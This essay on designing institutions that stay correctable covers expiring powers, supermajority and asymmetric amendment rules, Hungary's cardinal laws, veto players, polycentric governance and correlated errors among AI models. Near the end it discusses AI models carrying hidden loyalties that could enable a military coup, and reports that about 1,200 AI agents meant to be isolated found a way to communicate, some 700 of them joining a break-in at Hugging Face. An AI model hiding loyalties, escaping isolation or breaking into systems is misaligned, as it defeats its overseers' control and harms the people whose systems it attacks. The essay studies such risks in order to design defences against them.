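Expiry dates might also make ambitious agreements possible by letting people start small. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, imagines that the country leading in AI pauses frontier development for one month. Its leaders may then decide they need another month, and after that several more. A month is much easier to agree on than decades, and leaders would make each decision with newer information and better AI advice. Similarly, a world convention might spend a month writing a constitution that lasts only a year, and then negotiate again.

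MacAskill himself describes how the same process can go wrong. A world government that can keep itself in power for ten years may use them to secure another 20, and then use those to secure 40 more, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". In a comment on the essay, Jacob Watts objects that constitutions that each last longer than the one before also describe a world sliding into lock-in, first for a month, then for a year, and so on.

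Watts is right that continued agreement and lock-in can look the same from outside. Both consist of a series of renewals, each of which may seem reasonable at the time. The difference is whether people can still refuse. If they could stop the tenth extension as easily as the first, 70 years of renewals show only that they kept agreeing. If those in power have taken control of the press or the vote count, the renewal vote is a formality and the lock-in has already happened.

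Some rules would make temporary powers less likely to become permanent. No extension should be longer than the one before, the people whose power is up for renewal should not control the vote, and the arrangement that power returns to should be kept in working order. These rules don't help if the government can ignore the result, and many presidents have found ways around term limits.

Another commenter, OscarD, argues that people who want fast AI development may oppose a one-month pause because they see it as the start of a very long one. A fixed limit on the total length of the pause might reassure them, but it would give up some of the flexibility MacAskill wants.

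### Leaving terms for later

A deal between rivals such as the United States and China may be too dangerous to let expire. Contract and treaty law offers ways to keep an agreement while leaving some of its terms for later decision:

- An option lets one party accept an offer at a later date, and prevents the other from withdrawing it in the meantime.
- A standard such as "a fair share" lets the parties work out the amount once they know the facts.
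- A renegotiation clause releases them from certain duties in defined circumstances, so that they can agree on new ones.
- An arbitration clause gives an outsider authority to settle what they cannot.
- Courts may also excuse someone from a contract when circumstances change drastically, as when a wartime blackout makes a rented neon sign useless.

These tools suit agreements about advanced AI, where the parties can't list the possible outcomes. But flexible terms are easier to exploit. A country that has gained an overwhelming lead may ignore an arbitrator who disagrees with its view of a fair share. The parties can reduce this risk by setting limits at the start. For example, they might agree that each will receive at least 30 percent of the gains and let the arbitrator divide only the rest. That gives the weaker side a clear claim, though it still needs a way to enforce it.

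### Powers should expire, but limits on power should not

An expiry date favours whoever benefits if renewal fails. Officials have to ask again for a surveillance power that lapses, but if a limit on surveillance lapses, they gain freedom without a vote, and they need only one ally with a veto to block its renewal. Designers should therefore put end dates on powers but not on the limits to those powers.

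The US independent counsel law shows what can happen otherwise. In 1978 Congress provided for special prosecutors to investigate senior officials, but set the provision to expire after five years. Congress renewed it several times and finally let it lapse, which freed officials from this scrutiny without anyone having to pass a law. But many politicians in both parties had come to think that the prosecutors had too much freedom. The law both limited officials and gave prosecutors power, so it does not fit neatly under the rule.

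Regulation of AI companies likewise gives power to a government and limits the power of a company. Drafters can ask who would be freer if a provision lapsed, and whether they could cause the lapse. If a powerful company could escape safety rules by persuading a single committee to do nothing, those rules should not expire. But the regulator's authority to seize computers or read private messages should have an end date. When one statute contains both kinds of provision, its drafters should separate them, so that a lapse in the authority does not remove the safeguards on information officials have already collected.

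Limits on power can still become outdated. A safety rule might apply only to AI systems trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and that threshold could soon be too high or too low. Legislators can schedule regular reviews of such rules but keep each rule in force until they agree on a better one. This puts less pressure on them than an expiration date would, but if a review is late, the old safeguard remains in force instead of lapsing.

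Under the US Constitution's army clause, funding for the army expires unless Congress votes to renew it at least every two years. The two-year limit itself has no end date, and removing it would take a constitutional amendment.

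## How hard it should be to change the rules

A US constitutional amendment, such as one to remove the two-year limit on army funding, normally needs approval from two thirds of each house of Congress and then three quarters of the states. Requiring a supermajority, meaning a set share of votes above one half, protects good rules from a temporary majority but protects mistakes equally well, so a designer has to decide how large a majority to require and for which rules.

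### Being outvoted and failing to agree

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock worked out the basic trade-off in their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter "A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions", they imagine someone choosing a voting rule without knowing which side they will be on in later votes. Two costs depend on Nₐ, the number of people out of N who must agree to a decision.

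External costs, C(Nₐ), are the harm a person can expect from other people's decisions that go against that person's interests. They are highest when any single member can act for the whole group, as in a town where any resident can order street repairs at everyone's expense. They fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero when everyone must agree, because each person can then block a decision that would harm them.

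Decision costs, D(Nₐ), are the time and effort of reaching agreement, including the value of good bargains that people never strike. They rise slowly at first, because a group can replace a member who asks too much. Near unanimity they rise steeply, since each voter can hold out for most of the gains. If only these costs mattered, the best rule would be dictatorship, as Buchanan and Tullock note in *The Costs of Decision-Making*. The best rule overall is the one with the lowest total:

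total cost = C(Nₐ) + D(Nₐ)

The total cost is lowest where requiring one more person's agreement would add as much to decision costs as it would take off external costs. Suppose that x is the required share of votes, external costs (the expected harm) are 100(1 − x) and decision costs are 16x/(1 − x). The total is 66 if half must agree, 64 at 60 percent, which is the minimum, and 73 at 75 percent. If the expected harm were four times as large, the minimum would move to 80 percent. Buchanan and Tullock therefore expected people to want something close to unanimity for decisions that could take away their basic rights or property, and a lower bar for matters such as schooling and fire safety.

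The theory assumes that people don't know whether they will win or lose later votes. Members of a group that expects to win every time have no selfish reason to protect the losers, and Buchanan and Tullock concede that their analysis has little relevance to a society divided in that way. The theory also assumes that everyone affected has a vote. Future people have none, so an entrenched rule can harm them even if everyone alive agrees to it. Jefferson objected to perpetual laws for this reason.

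### Voting on the voting rule

Buchanan and Tullock assume that people agree unanimously on the first set of rules. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barberà and Jackson (2004) ask which rules would last once people can vote to change them. They call a rule that requires s votes self-stable if no alternative rule would get s votes to replace it.

In one of their examples, a society has six reformers, each 99 percent likely to favour any given change, and four conservatives, each 1 percent likely to. The reformers would like four votes to be enough to pass a change. If exactly four people favour a change, they are almost certainly all reformers, so each reformer has nearly a two-thirds chance of being among them. With only three supporters, the chance is just under half. By similar reasoning, the conservatives would like a change to require eight votes.

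Ordinary majority rule takes six votes here, so the six reformers can lower the bar to four. The four conservatives then have enough votes to raise it again. Only a bar of seven or eight would last, because the reformers could not lower it alone. Majority rule fails this test even though, in the model, it gives people what they want more often than any other rule. Barberà and Jackson also describe a society of five in which no rule is self-stable. Three members would lower the bar from three votes to two, and the other two would then raise it back to three.

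A separate, stricter rule for changing the voting rule can solve this. Majority rule for ordinary business is always self-stable if changing it requires unanimity, but not always if changing it requires only two thirds. A strict voting rule that can be changed under a looser one is very fragile. Until 2000, California school bonds needed two thirds of the vote, but a simple majority could change that requirement. Proposition 39 lowered it to 55 percent after passing with 53.4 percent of the vote.

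Barberà and Jackson set out to explain which constitutions survive, and a bad rule can be stable. But the Californian case shows a risk of making entrenched rules easy to remove, because lowering the vote needed to repeal a protection also weakens the protection.

### Formal rules and habits

In *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment* (1994), the political scientist Donald Lutz tried to measure how much the formal amendment procedure matters by scoring the difficulty of each step and adding up the scores. Across US states and a sample of countries, people amended constitutions less often where the procedure was harder, and more often where the constitution was longer.

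The formal procedure alone can't explain how often a constitution is amended. One study surveyed in *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* ranks Germany's and Japan's constitutions as equally difficult to amend, and among the hardest. Yet by 2022 Germany had amended its constitution more than 60 times since 1949, while Japan had never amended the one that took effect in 1947.

Ginsburg and Melton's *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015) concludes that "amendment culture", a shared attitude towards changing the constitution, predicts amendments better than the formal rule does. But the paper measures culture by how often a country amended its previous constitution, and countries often keep the same amendment procedure when they write a new one. On this measure the United States has almost no amendment culture, because nobody amended its first constitution,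 the Articles of Confederation. But the Articles required all 13 states to agree to any amendment, and proposals failed because one state refused, so the low US score at least partly reflects the unanimity rule. Culture probably matters a good deal, but this evidence doesn't show that designers can ignore the formal threshold.

Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton have also studied how long constitutions last. The average is about 19 years worldwide and 43 in democracies, according to the legal scholar Richard Albert in The Sun's *Made to Be Broken*. The worldwide average, which matches Jefferson's figure only by coincidence, is low partly because it includes constitutions that lasted a year or even a month.

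In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that constitutions tend to last longer if many groups took part in writing them, if they are detailed and if they are fairly easy to amend. People who can't amend a constitution that no longer suits them may replace it. The link with flexibility may also arise because countries whose parties get along find amendments easier to pass and have less reason to start again. A constitution's long life doesn't prove that it is correctable if a ruler makes the amendments.

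### When amendment serves the ruler

The legal scholar David Landau, in his 2013 article "Abusive Constitutionalism", defines the term as using constitutional amendment or replacement to make a state significantly less democratic. A president with a large majority might abolish term limits, then enlarge the constitutional court and fill the new seats with allies. Every step can be legal, so the courts and foreign governments that would condemn a coup have fewer grounds to object.

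Making all amendments harder to pass would make it harder for leaders to entrench themselves, but it would also leave ordinary mistakes in place, and a popular leader may win enough votes anyway. Rosalind Dixon and David Landau therefore propose tiered constitutional design, in which most provisions stay fairly easy to amend, but those that protect the change of power, such as term limits and the independence of courts, have higher thresholds. South Africa already uses tiers. Changing the values in the first section of its constitution, which include regular elections and multi-party government, requires 75 percent of the National Assembly, while most other provisions require two thirds.

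It makes sense to make some rules harder to change than others, since a decision that keeps a ruler in office can do far more harm than a change in the tax rate. The danger is that drafters will put their favourite policies in the hardest-to-change tier along with the safeguards.

### Hungary's cardinal laws

Hungary has had laws that require a two-thirds vote in parliament since its transition to democracy. The legal scholar Beáta Bakó explains in Verfassungsblog's *The Big Lie of Two Thirds Majority* (2026) that these laws were meant to make parties compromise on matters such as elections, courts and citizenship. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two thirds of the seats in 2010 and adopted a new constitution in 2011. It renamed these laws "cardinal laws" and extended them to ordinary policy, including pensions and some taxes. Gizińska (2026) counts about 35 protected areas in *Amending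 Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power*. Molnár (2026) states the aim in the headline *Orbán meg akarta kötni a következő tíz kormány kezét* ("Orbán wanted to tie the hands of the next ten governments").

The two-thirds rule did not produce compromise, because it applied to seats rather than votes. Fidesz abolished the second round of voting in single-member districts and gave the parties of winning candidates extra votes in the national count. In 2014 it won two thirds of the seats with about 45 percent of the list vote. A party with that many seats can pass any cardinal law alone, and a successor with 55 percent of the seats can't repeal it on its own.

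In April 2026 the same electoral system helped Fidesz's opponents. Péter Magyar's Tisza party won two thirds of the seats, with a higher share of both votes and seats than Fidesz ever had, according to Südosteuropa-Gesellschaft (2026). Had it won slightly fewer seats, it could have appointed ministers but not changed the protected tax rules. Fidesz appointees on the Budget Council could also have vetoed its budget, and the president may dissolve parliament if there is no budget by the end of March. Hungarians could dismiss their government peacefully, which is Popper's test, but without a two-thirds majority the new government would have been unable to correct much.

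Holding two thirds of the seats made major constitutional changes possible. An amendment in June limited prime ministers to eight years in office, counting past terms. OSW (2026), a Polish research centre, reports that this bars Orbán, who has served 20. The same amendment abolished the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Fidesz had set up to investigate foreign influence. *Hungarian MPs push through constitutional amendment removing President Tamas Sulyok* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) reports that a larger amendment passed on 13 July by 139 votes to six, with Fidesz boycotting the session.

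The July amendment ended the requirement that taxes, public finances, state property and farmland be governed by cardinal laws, which need a two-thirds majority, so a future government with an ordinary majority can change policy on them. It also ended the Budget Council's veto, removed the president, and restored a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges, which ended the terms of four of the 15. The government kept the two-thirds requirement for subjects it considered essential to a stable constitutional democracy, such as voting rights and the workings of the Constitutional Court.

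Much of what Fidesz built is still there. In *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026) point out that the constitution still lets the state suspend some people's citizenship, restricts the rights of sexual minorities and criminalises homelessness. They also think Tisza should have ended the term of every constitutional judge whom Fidesz chose without meaningful opposition involvement. Tisza had the votes to make all these changes, so leaving them out was a political choice and not a result of the two-thirds rule.

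The removals were contentious even among people who wanted Fidesz's system dismantled. Fixed terms keep officials independent, and a government that can end them by amendment can remove any official who obstructs it. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026) argues that officials' independence exists to protect the rule of law, so those who helped to erode the rule of law can lose that independence. The committee wanted the government to give detailed public reasons and consult widely first. The government allowed five days for comments, although the committee reads the law as requiring at least eight, and justified removing the president with a vague reference to lost public trust. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) objected that the plan lacked due process.

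A new 12-year limit on serving in parliament is harder to defend. It will keep 22 of Fidesz's 52 members from standing again, and the Helsinki Committee found that the government had never mentioned it before publishing the draft. The limit may be a good rule, but it wasn't urgent, and at the next election it mostly hurts the opposition.

The underlying weakness remains after the election, since any party with two thirds of the seats can still rewrite the constitution alone. Magyar has promised a new constitution, and in December 2026 the government published a bill to set up a 40-member drafting body with seats for the opposition, civil groups and universities. But Gábor (2026) reports in *Így készül az új alkotmány* that the body will have no power to decide and that the government will write the final text.

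### Harder to entrench than to undo

Hungary required the same two-thirds majority to put a subject on the protected list as to take it off. A party that had that majority once could therefore bind every later government that fell short of it. An asymmetric rule would make it harder to protect a subject than to remove the protection.

Suppose that entrenching a rule took four fifths of parliament and removing an entrenchment took three fifths. Fidesz would have needed opposition votes to entrench its tax policy, and a successor with 60 percent of the seats could have undone it. Tisza's 139 votes would have been enough to remove every entrenchment that Fidesz added, but creating new ones would have taken 160 of the 199 votes.

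The cost curve supports this difference. Entrenchment has unusually high external costs because it binds later people who have no vote on it, while removing an entrenchment lets those people decide for themselves. Removal should still require more than a simple majority, or protected rules would be as weak as California's rule on school bonds.

One objection is that constitutions also entrench basic rights. Under these thresholds, a party with 60 percent of the seats could repeal the protection of free speech, and restoring it would take 80 percent. Over a long enough period, protections would tend to disappear.

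One way to decide how hard a rule change should be is to classify it by its effect. Abolishing a term limit makes a ruler harder to remove, so it should count as entrenching and require a four-fifths vote, even though it only deletes a line of text. The same goes for abolishing free speech or taking the vote away from a minority, because people need free speech and the vote to correct their government.

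This does not cover every right. A government could legalise torture or ban a small religion without making itself any harder to dismiss. The objection is correct in these cases, so the asymmetric rule needs an exception. Buchanan and Tullock's argument provides one, because these decisions would severely harm the people who were outvoted, which justifies a high bar whether or not anyone is trying to stay in power. The lower bar for removal would then apply to ordinary policies, such as pensions and taxes, and to clauses that take rights away, such as Hungary's on suspending citizenship.

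Somebody still has to decide which changes count as entrenching, and every government will describe its own changes as restoring democracy. Tisza's limit on prime ministers makes rulers easier to replace, but it also disqualifies the party's main rival. Its limit on members of parliament weakens the opposition more than the government, so there is a fair case for requiring a four-fifths majority to pass it. A constitutional court could rule on such questions, but Fidesz had filled Hungary's court with its own nominees.

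Designers can avoid relying entirely on a court by requiring agreement outside parliament. Bakó proposes that voters approve changes to electoral law in a referendum, and that any centralisation of power require the consent of a certain share of local governments. Designers can also require a delay between votes. Sweden's parliament has to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between, so voters can remove a majority whose plans alarm them. A country could require this procedure to entrench a rule and a single three-fifths vote to remove an entrenchment. Similar arrangements could govern who may rewrite a treaty, a company's charter or the written principles of an AI model.

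Some constitutions forbid certain amendments. Germany's, for example, protects human dignity and the basic principles of democracy from amendment, whereas in the United States no rule is unamendable, as Albert argues in *America's Amoral Constitution*. A ban may deter a faction that would otherwise bargain for the last few votes, and it gives judges a clear reason to strike an amendment down. But if the drafters were wrong, later people have no legal way to correct them. John Locke meant his 1669 constitution for Carolina to be unamendable, and he designed it to preserve a feudal order and prevent democracy. Unamendable clauses are therefore hard to justify except for the few rules that keep correction possible, and even for those a very high threshold for amendment may be safer.

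Any threshold for amending a constitution must also apply to changing the threshold itself and to replacing the constitution. In 1995 Hungary's parliament added a clause requiring four fifths of its members to approve the rules for drafting a new constitution. But amending that clause took only two thirds. Fidesz repealed it in 2010 and adopted its own constitution the following year.

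## Spreading power over many bodies that can say no

Fidesz could replace Hungary's constitution because a single election gave it enough seats in parliament. A country can guard against this by requiring constitutional changes to be approved by several bodies, such as two chambers elected in different ways, a president and the regional governments. Political scientists use the term "veto player" for any person or body that has to agree before a policy can change.

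### What can defeat the status quo

The political scientist George Tsebelis built a theory on this idea. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), he starts from the policy already in force, the status quo, and asks which alternatives every veto player would prefer to it. He calls the set of these alternatives the winset. If the winset is small, only a few changes can pass, and if it is empty, none can.

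Suppose policies lie along a line, the status quo is at 0, and everyone prefers whichever policy is closer to their own ideal. A veto player whose ideal is 3 will accept anything between 0 and 6, because 6 is as far from 3 as 0 is. One whose ideal is 4 will accept anything between 0 and 8, so the two can agree on anything between 0 and 6. If the first player's ideal were 1 instead of 3, they could agree only on policies between 0 and 2. If it were −1, the two would want to move in opposite directions and the policy would stay at 0. Change therefore gets harder as veto players' ideals move apart. Adding a veto player can make change harder but never easier, because a new player can only rule options out.

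A new veto player makes no difference if it accepts everything the existing players can agree on. For example, if two players are at 1 and 4 on a policy scale, adding one at 3 changes nothing. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". A French president from the same party as the parliamentary majority is no real check on it. But when the right won parliament under the Socialist president François Mitterrand, he refused to sign its ordinances. The majority then passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto.

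Hungary's Budget Council, with its Fidesz appointees, hardly checked Viktor Orbán but did check his successor. Designers therefore have to ask who picks each body's members, and when.

The evidence mostly supports the theory. Tsebelis examined major labour laws in 16 European countries and found that fewer passed where the veto players were further apart. After European governments agreed in 1987 to stop requiring unanimity for many decisions, they passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years. But in the United States, David Mayhew found that Congress passed about as many important laws when the parties shared power as when one party held the presidency and both chambers. Tsebelis replies that ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 of the 100 votes, so major bills nearly always need some support from the minority party. That is plausible, but it means the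 theory's predictions depend on which obstacles a researcher decides to count.

Vetoes protect bad policies as well as good ones. Federal countries, for example, tend to have more veto players. Tsebelis cites a study of 87 countries in the 1970s and 1980s in which Daniel Treisman found that inflation stayed low in rich federal countries and high in developing ones.

Power can also shift to people who can act without anyone's consent. Judges and officials have more freedom when lawmakers can't agree on a law to overrule them. The European Court of Justice, for example, drove much of European integration while governments still needed unanimity to pass laws. A president who builds a surveillance system without asking anyone benefits in the same way, because any body that could have blocked a law creating it can now block a law ending it. Some actions should therefore require consent in advance,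 since vetoes over legislation alone are not enough.

### Five bodies and one common shock

Suppose a faction needs the consent of five bodies to abolish elections. If it has a 0.3 chance of capturing each one, independently of the others, its chance of capturing all five is 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024, or about one in 400.

But the bodies may share a weakness. A landslide election might fill all five with the same party's supporters, or a terrorist attack might frighten them all into agreeing. If there is a 0.2 probability that such a shock wins over all five, the faction's chance of success is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0024, or about 0.20. Adding five more bodies with the same weakness would leave it at about 0.20. Two independent bodies would lower it to 0.09, so making the bodies independent matters more than adding more of them.

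Reformers need approval from the same five bodies. If each would independently pass a good repair with probability 0.8, all five will pass it only 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). A faction that only wants to keep a bad rule in place has a much easier task than one that wants to abolish elections, because it needs to capture only one body instead of all five. If it has a 0.3 chance of capturing each body, its chance of capturing at least one is 83 percent (1 − 0.7⁵).

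Requiring fewer consents helps reformers and factions alike. With five independent bodies and the same probabilities, the results are:

| Consents needed, out of five | Chance that a faction gets its harmful act through | Chance that a good repair passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 47% | 99% |
| 3 | 16% | 94% |
| 4 | 3% | 74% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 33% |

### Many consents to act, few to stop

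Different decisions call for different rows of the table. Abolishing elections or giving one person sole command of an automated army could destroy the means of correction, so all five bodies should have to consent. Ordinary repairs should need the consent of perhaps three. With three, a faction would get a harmful measure through 16 percent of the time, which is tolerable if the next majority can reverse it.

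Stopping a program is usually reversible, so it should require even fewer approvals. The Australian tribunal that heard Robodebt appeals could only set aside one person's debt at a time. If it could have ordered a one-month suspension of every debt based on income averaging, the government would have had to defend the method in 2017 instead of 2019.

If any one body can stop a measure, a captured body can also use that power to obstruct the others. One remedy is to let a single body pause a measure for, say, 30 days, and require three bodies to extend the pause. Each body should get only one such pause per measure, or it could renew the pause forever.

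Stopping or delaying something can do lasting harm. Halting welfare payments for 30 days could leave people homeless. Postponing an election keeps a government in office past its term, so it should require approval from as many bodies as abolishing a term limit does.

A country can require more parties to agree on some subjects than on others. The United States requires three veto players to agree to an ordinary law but lets its central bank set interest rates alone. Scandinavian countries add employers and unions to pay decisions that a government might otherwise make by itself. Tsebelis warns constitution writers not to expect one structure to provide both stability and quick change.

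### Many centres that can act alone

Veto players are slow because they have to act together. Under polycentric governance, many formally independent decision centres can each act within their own area. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren introduced the concept in 1961 to describe American metropolitan areas, where many towns, counties and special districts supplied public services. Reformers thought this was chaotic and wanted to merge the governments. The three replied that separate governments may work well together by competing, signing contracts and taking disputes to a shared authority, and that only evidence could show whether they did.

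Reformers have much better odds when each town can decide for itself. If five towns each have a 0.8 chance of adopting a good repair, at least one will almost certainly adopt it, and towns that haven't can watch what happens. A faction that captured one town would not control the others.

Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested the case for mergers by studying the police. *Using Citizen Surveys to Evaluate the Organization of Policing* (Whitaker, Ostrom and Parks, 1977) describes a first study in Indianapolis. It compared three independent towns, which had forces of 18 to 25 officers, with adjacent neighbourhoods that had similar residents and housing but were policed by the city's force of more than 1,100. People in the city neighbourhoods said they were victims of crime more often and got less help, slower responses and less follow-up from the police. The large force did not do better on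 any measure. But the towns spent $12.76 per person, against an estimated $10.72 in the city neighbourhoods, so the study couldn't show which kind of force was more efficient.

Studies in Grand Rapids and Nashville had similar results. Officers from small and large forces stopped residents about equally often, which was evidence against one explanation the researchers considered, that small forces were popular because they were lenient with local people.

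The difference in spending was much greater around Chicago. Ostrom and Whitaker's *Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness* compared two poor Black villages with three similar neighbourhoods inside the city. Chicago spent over 14 times as much on policing each neighbourhood as a village spent on its whole force. The villages relied heavily on part-time officers paid $1.60 an hour, and often lost their best ones to towns that paid more. Yet on 15 measures of residents' experiences and opinions, the villages did about as well as the city on eight and better on seven.

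In a larger study of 44 neighbourhoods around St. Louis, police departments with 11 to 76 officers did better on several measures than either smaller or larger ones. For example, 79 percent of their neighbourhoods scored above average for rapid response, compared with 33 percent for smaller departments and 9 percent for the largest. Large departments did better on one measure, since fewer of their residents knew someone the police had mistreated.

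The researchers matched neighbourhoods but could not assign police forces at random, so people who chose to live in an independent town may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure. The surveys also covered only everyday patrol, not work such as murder investigations. They are still good evidence against the national commissions' repeated claim that merging police forces reliably improves service.

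In Nepal, researchers working with Elinor Ostrom used existing case studies and site visits to compare 229 irrigation systems, some run by farmers and others by government agencies. The farmers' systems were generally in better repair and grew more food. They also delivered more water to fields at the far end of the canals, which is difficult because farmers upstream can take water first. *Water Security and Farmer-Managed Irrigation Systems of Nepal* reports the same three advantages. The farmers met regularly, wrote their own rules, appointed monitors and punished people who broke the rules, so those who noticed a problem could also fix it. *Institutional Change of Farmer-Managed Irrigation Systems* (2024) describes how farmers have since changed their rules as Nepal's agriculture came under new strains. These changes suggest that the systems are correctable, but they don't show that the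 new rules are better.

### Coordination and races to the bottom

The police forces of the two villages near Chicago exchanged help with their neighbours and relied on the county sheriff for investigations and laboratory work, although critics had expected small forces to coordinate badly. But cooperation is harder when one place gains at another's expense. One of the villages had long been known as a speed trap. Until shortly before the study, traffic fines had paid for most of its police, and drivers passing through had no vote there.

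Local control can also lose its benefits as it spreads. *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* (2016) reports that community policing, which Ostrom's findings had supported, later proved generally ineffective across the United States. It attributes this to the way federal, state and local agencies interact. If so, formally independent police departments may have had less freedom in practice than those in the original studies.

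A race to the bottom is a more serious problem, because every government can act sensibly and all of them still end up worse off. Suppose two states compete for AI data centres worth 10 in total. If both keep a safety rule, each gets 5. If only one drops the rule, it gets all 10 but suffers 3 in harm, for a net 7, and the other gets nothing. If both drop it, each gets 5 − 3 = 2. Each state does better by dropping the rule whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 instead of 5.

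A shared minimum standard stops states from undercutting each other on safety while leaving each free to set a stricter one. But somebody has to enforce the minimum, and an authority that can overrule every state on safety might try to overrule them on other things. Its powers should therefore cover only the subjects on which states would otherwise undercut each other.

Independent governments may also depend on the same supplier. If the sheriff's laboratory had mishandled evidence, both villages near Chicago could have charged the wrong people, even if their own officers had worked carefully. Governments that buy advanced AI face this problem on a much larger scale.

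### Several suppliers, several overseers

Forethought proposes that armed forces buy AI from more than one provider, that several branches of government oversee its use, and that developers disclose enough for outsiders to spot danger. It worries that a leader could seize power with AI systems that are loyal to one person, perhaps secretly. If all of an army's drones ran on one company's model, a hidden loyalty in that model could be enough for a coup.

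Buying military AI from more suppliers reduces the risk of a coup only if no supplier's systems could carry one out alone. Suppose each of five suppliers independently has a 10 percent chance of hiding a loyalty in its model. The chance that at least one does so is 41 percent, so if any one supplier's systems could take the capital, having five suppliers is more dangerous than having one. If a coup would need all five, the chance that all of them have hidden loyalties is one in 100,000. An army should therefore divide weapons and communications among suppliers so that a large operation needs several of them, while letting any one commander halt an attack.

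Oversight by several branches has the weakness Tsebelis identified, since a president, a legislature and a court may all answer to one party. It helps if the branches' members take office at different times and the opposition has guaranteed seats on oversight committees. Each branch also needs its own technical staff so that it doesn't have to rely on what the defence ministry tells it.

Chip production already gives several countries some power over AI. Essential parts of the supply chain are in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, and factories and chip-making machines take a long time to build. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests that other countries could restrain a leading AI country by threatening to withhold components. A consortium of governments that controlled the whole chain would be harder for other countries to restrain, though its members could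 still oppose any member that became authoritarian.

Chip-making can be spread over countries in two ways, with opposite effects on vetoes. If each country makes a different essential part, any one of them can stop production. If each can make complete chips, an earthquake or invasion in one does less damage, but no country can stop the others. Forethought wants democratic allies to build more data centres and the most advanced chip factories, which would give those countries their own computing power but might weaken Taiwan's current leverage. Refusing to sell parts works slowly because it doesn't switch off chips already running. It is more useful against a country that needs years of new chips to get ahead than against one that already has enough.

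### When every body consults the same model

A legislature, a court and an audit office could be independent in law and still ask the same AI model whether a program is legal. If the model is wrong, all three may approve the program. Using a different company's model in each body may not prevent this, because recent evidence suggests that different models make many of the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, though the two had no publicly stated connection. A buyer therefore can't tell from the companies' names whether two models are independent.

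*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found the same problem in a test of Colombian law. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. Weaker models in the group could account for some of that gap. But at least one model had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, so the vote often rejected a correct answer that somebody should have looked at.

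*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If n forecasters make equally large errors and every pair has correlation r, averaging their forecasts is worth as much as averaging this many independent ones:

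effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

At a correlation of 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and no number of models would be worth more than 1.3. The paper puts the usual correlation among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, three people are worth about 2.1 independent forecasters. The gap may be smaller than this, because the human figures come from earlier research and everybody who forecasts the same events is surprised by the same accidents. GPT-4o is an old model by now, but newer models may be no more independent if more accurate models share more errors.

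These tests measure honest mistakes. Using several suppliers can still protect against a plot, because a company that hides a loyalty in its own model doesn't put it in a competitor's. But AI systems may also start working together without permission. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, recounts how in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate. About 700 of them took part in breaking into the AI platform Hugging Face, and they didn't need the consent of the other 500 or so.

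Törnberg recommends choosing AI reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families. Törnberg also recommends recording which model each reviewer uses and having reviewers submit their judgments before seeing one another's. These measures require few resources and make shared errors easier to trace, though the evidence from Colombian law suggests that many shared errors will remain. When models disagree, a person should look at the minority's reasons instead of just counting votes.

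Bodies that share a single model still keep some independence, because their officials have different interests and can reject its advice. How much they keep depends on whether the officials actually reject it. Suppose that five bodies all use one model and each has the same 0.3 chance of capture as before. If there is a 5 percent chance that the model is compromised and every body follows it, the chance that all five approve a harmful act rises from 0.24 percent to about 5.2 percent. If one of the five makes its decisions without the model, the chance falls to about 1.7 percent, and if two do, to about 0.7 percent. Those two bodies would work more slowly and need staff who can still read the files themselves.

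## Protecting dissent so that errors are noticed

Staff who can still read the files themselves are of little use if they lose their jobs for saying what they found. Several people noticed the fault in Australia's Robodebt scheme early, but their warnings had no effect. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives the classic argument for listening to dissenters, including those whose opinions almost everyone thinks false.

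Mill argued that people lose something by silencing an opinion, whether it is true or false. If it is true, they lose the chance to correct themselves. They may feel certain that it is false, but when they forbid others to hear it, they assume they cannot be wrong. Often the opinion is partly true and contains something the accepted view lacks. Even if it is entirely false, people who never have to answer it forget the reasons for their own beliefs and eventually barely understand those beliefs.

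Mill argued that we are justified in acting on a belief because others have been free to disprove it and have failed. This was his answer to the objection that governments have to act on their best judgment, including the judgment that an opinion is dangerous. A government that bans attempts to disprove its beliefs loses its grounds for confidence in them, even if they happen to be right. Mill didn't think truth would win without protection, and listed religious movements that persecution had crushed.

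Mill had no experimental evidence that dissent improves decisions. Later work has tested this claim and shown more precisely how agreement can lead to errors.

### When agreement is weak evidence

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved what is now called the jury theorem. If each voter has the same chance, above one half, of being right about a yes-or-no question, and the voters' errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100 percent as the group grows. When each voter is right 60 percent of the time, the majority in a group of 3 is right 65 percent of the time, in a group of 11 about 75 percent, and in a group of 101 about 98 percent. When each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, larger groups do worse, and the majority in a group of 101 is wrong 98 percent of the time.

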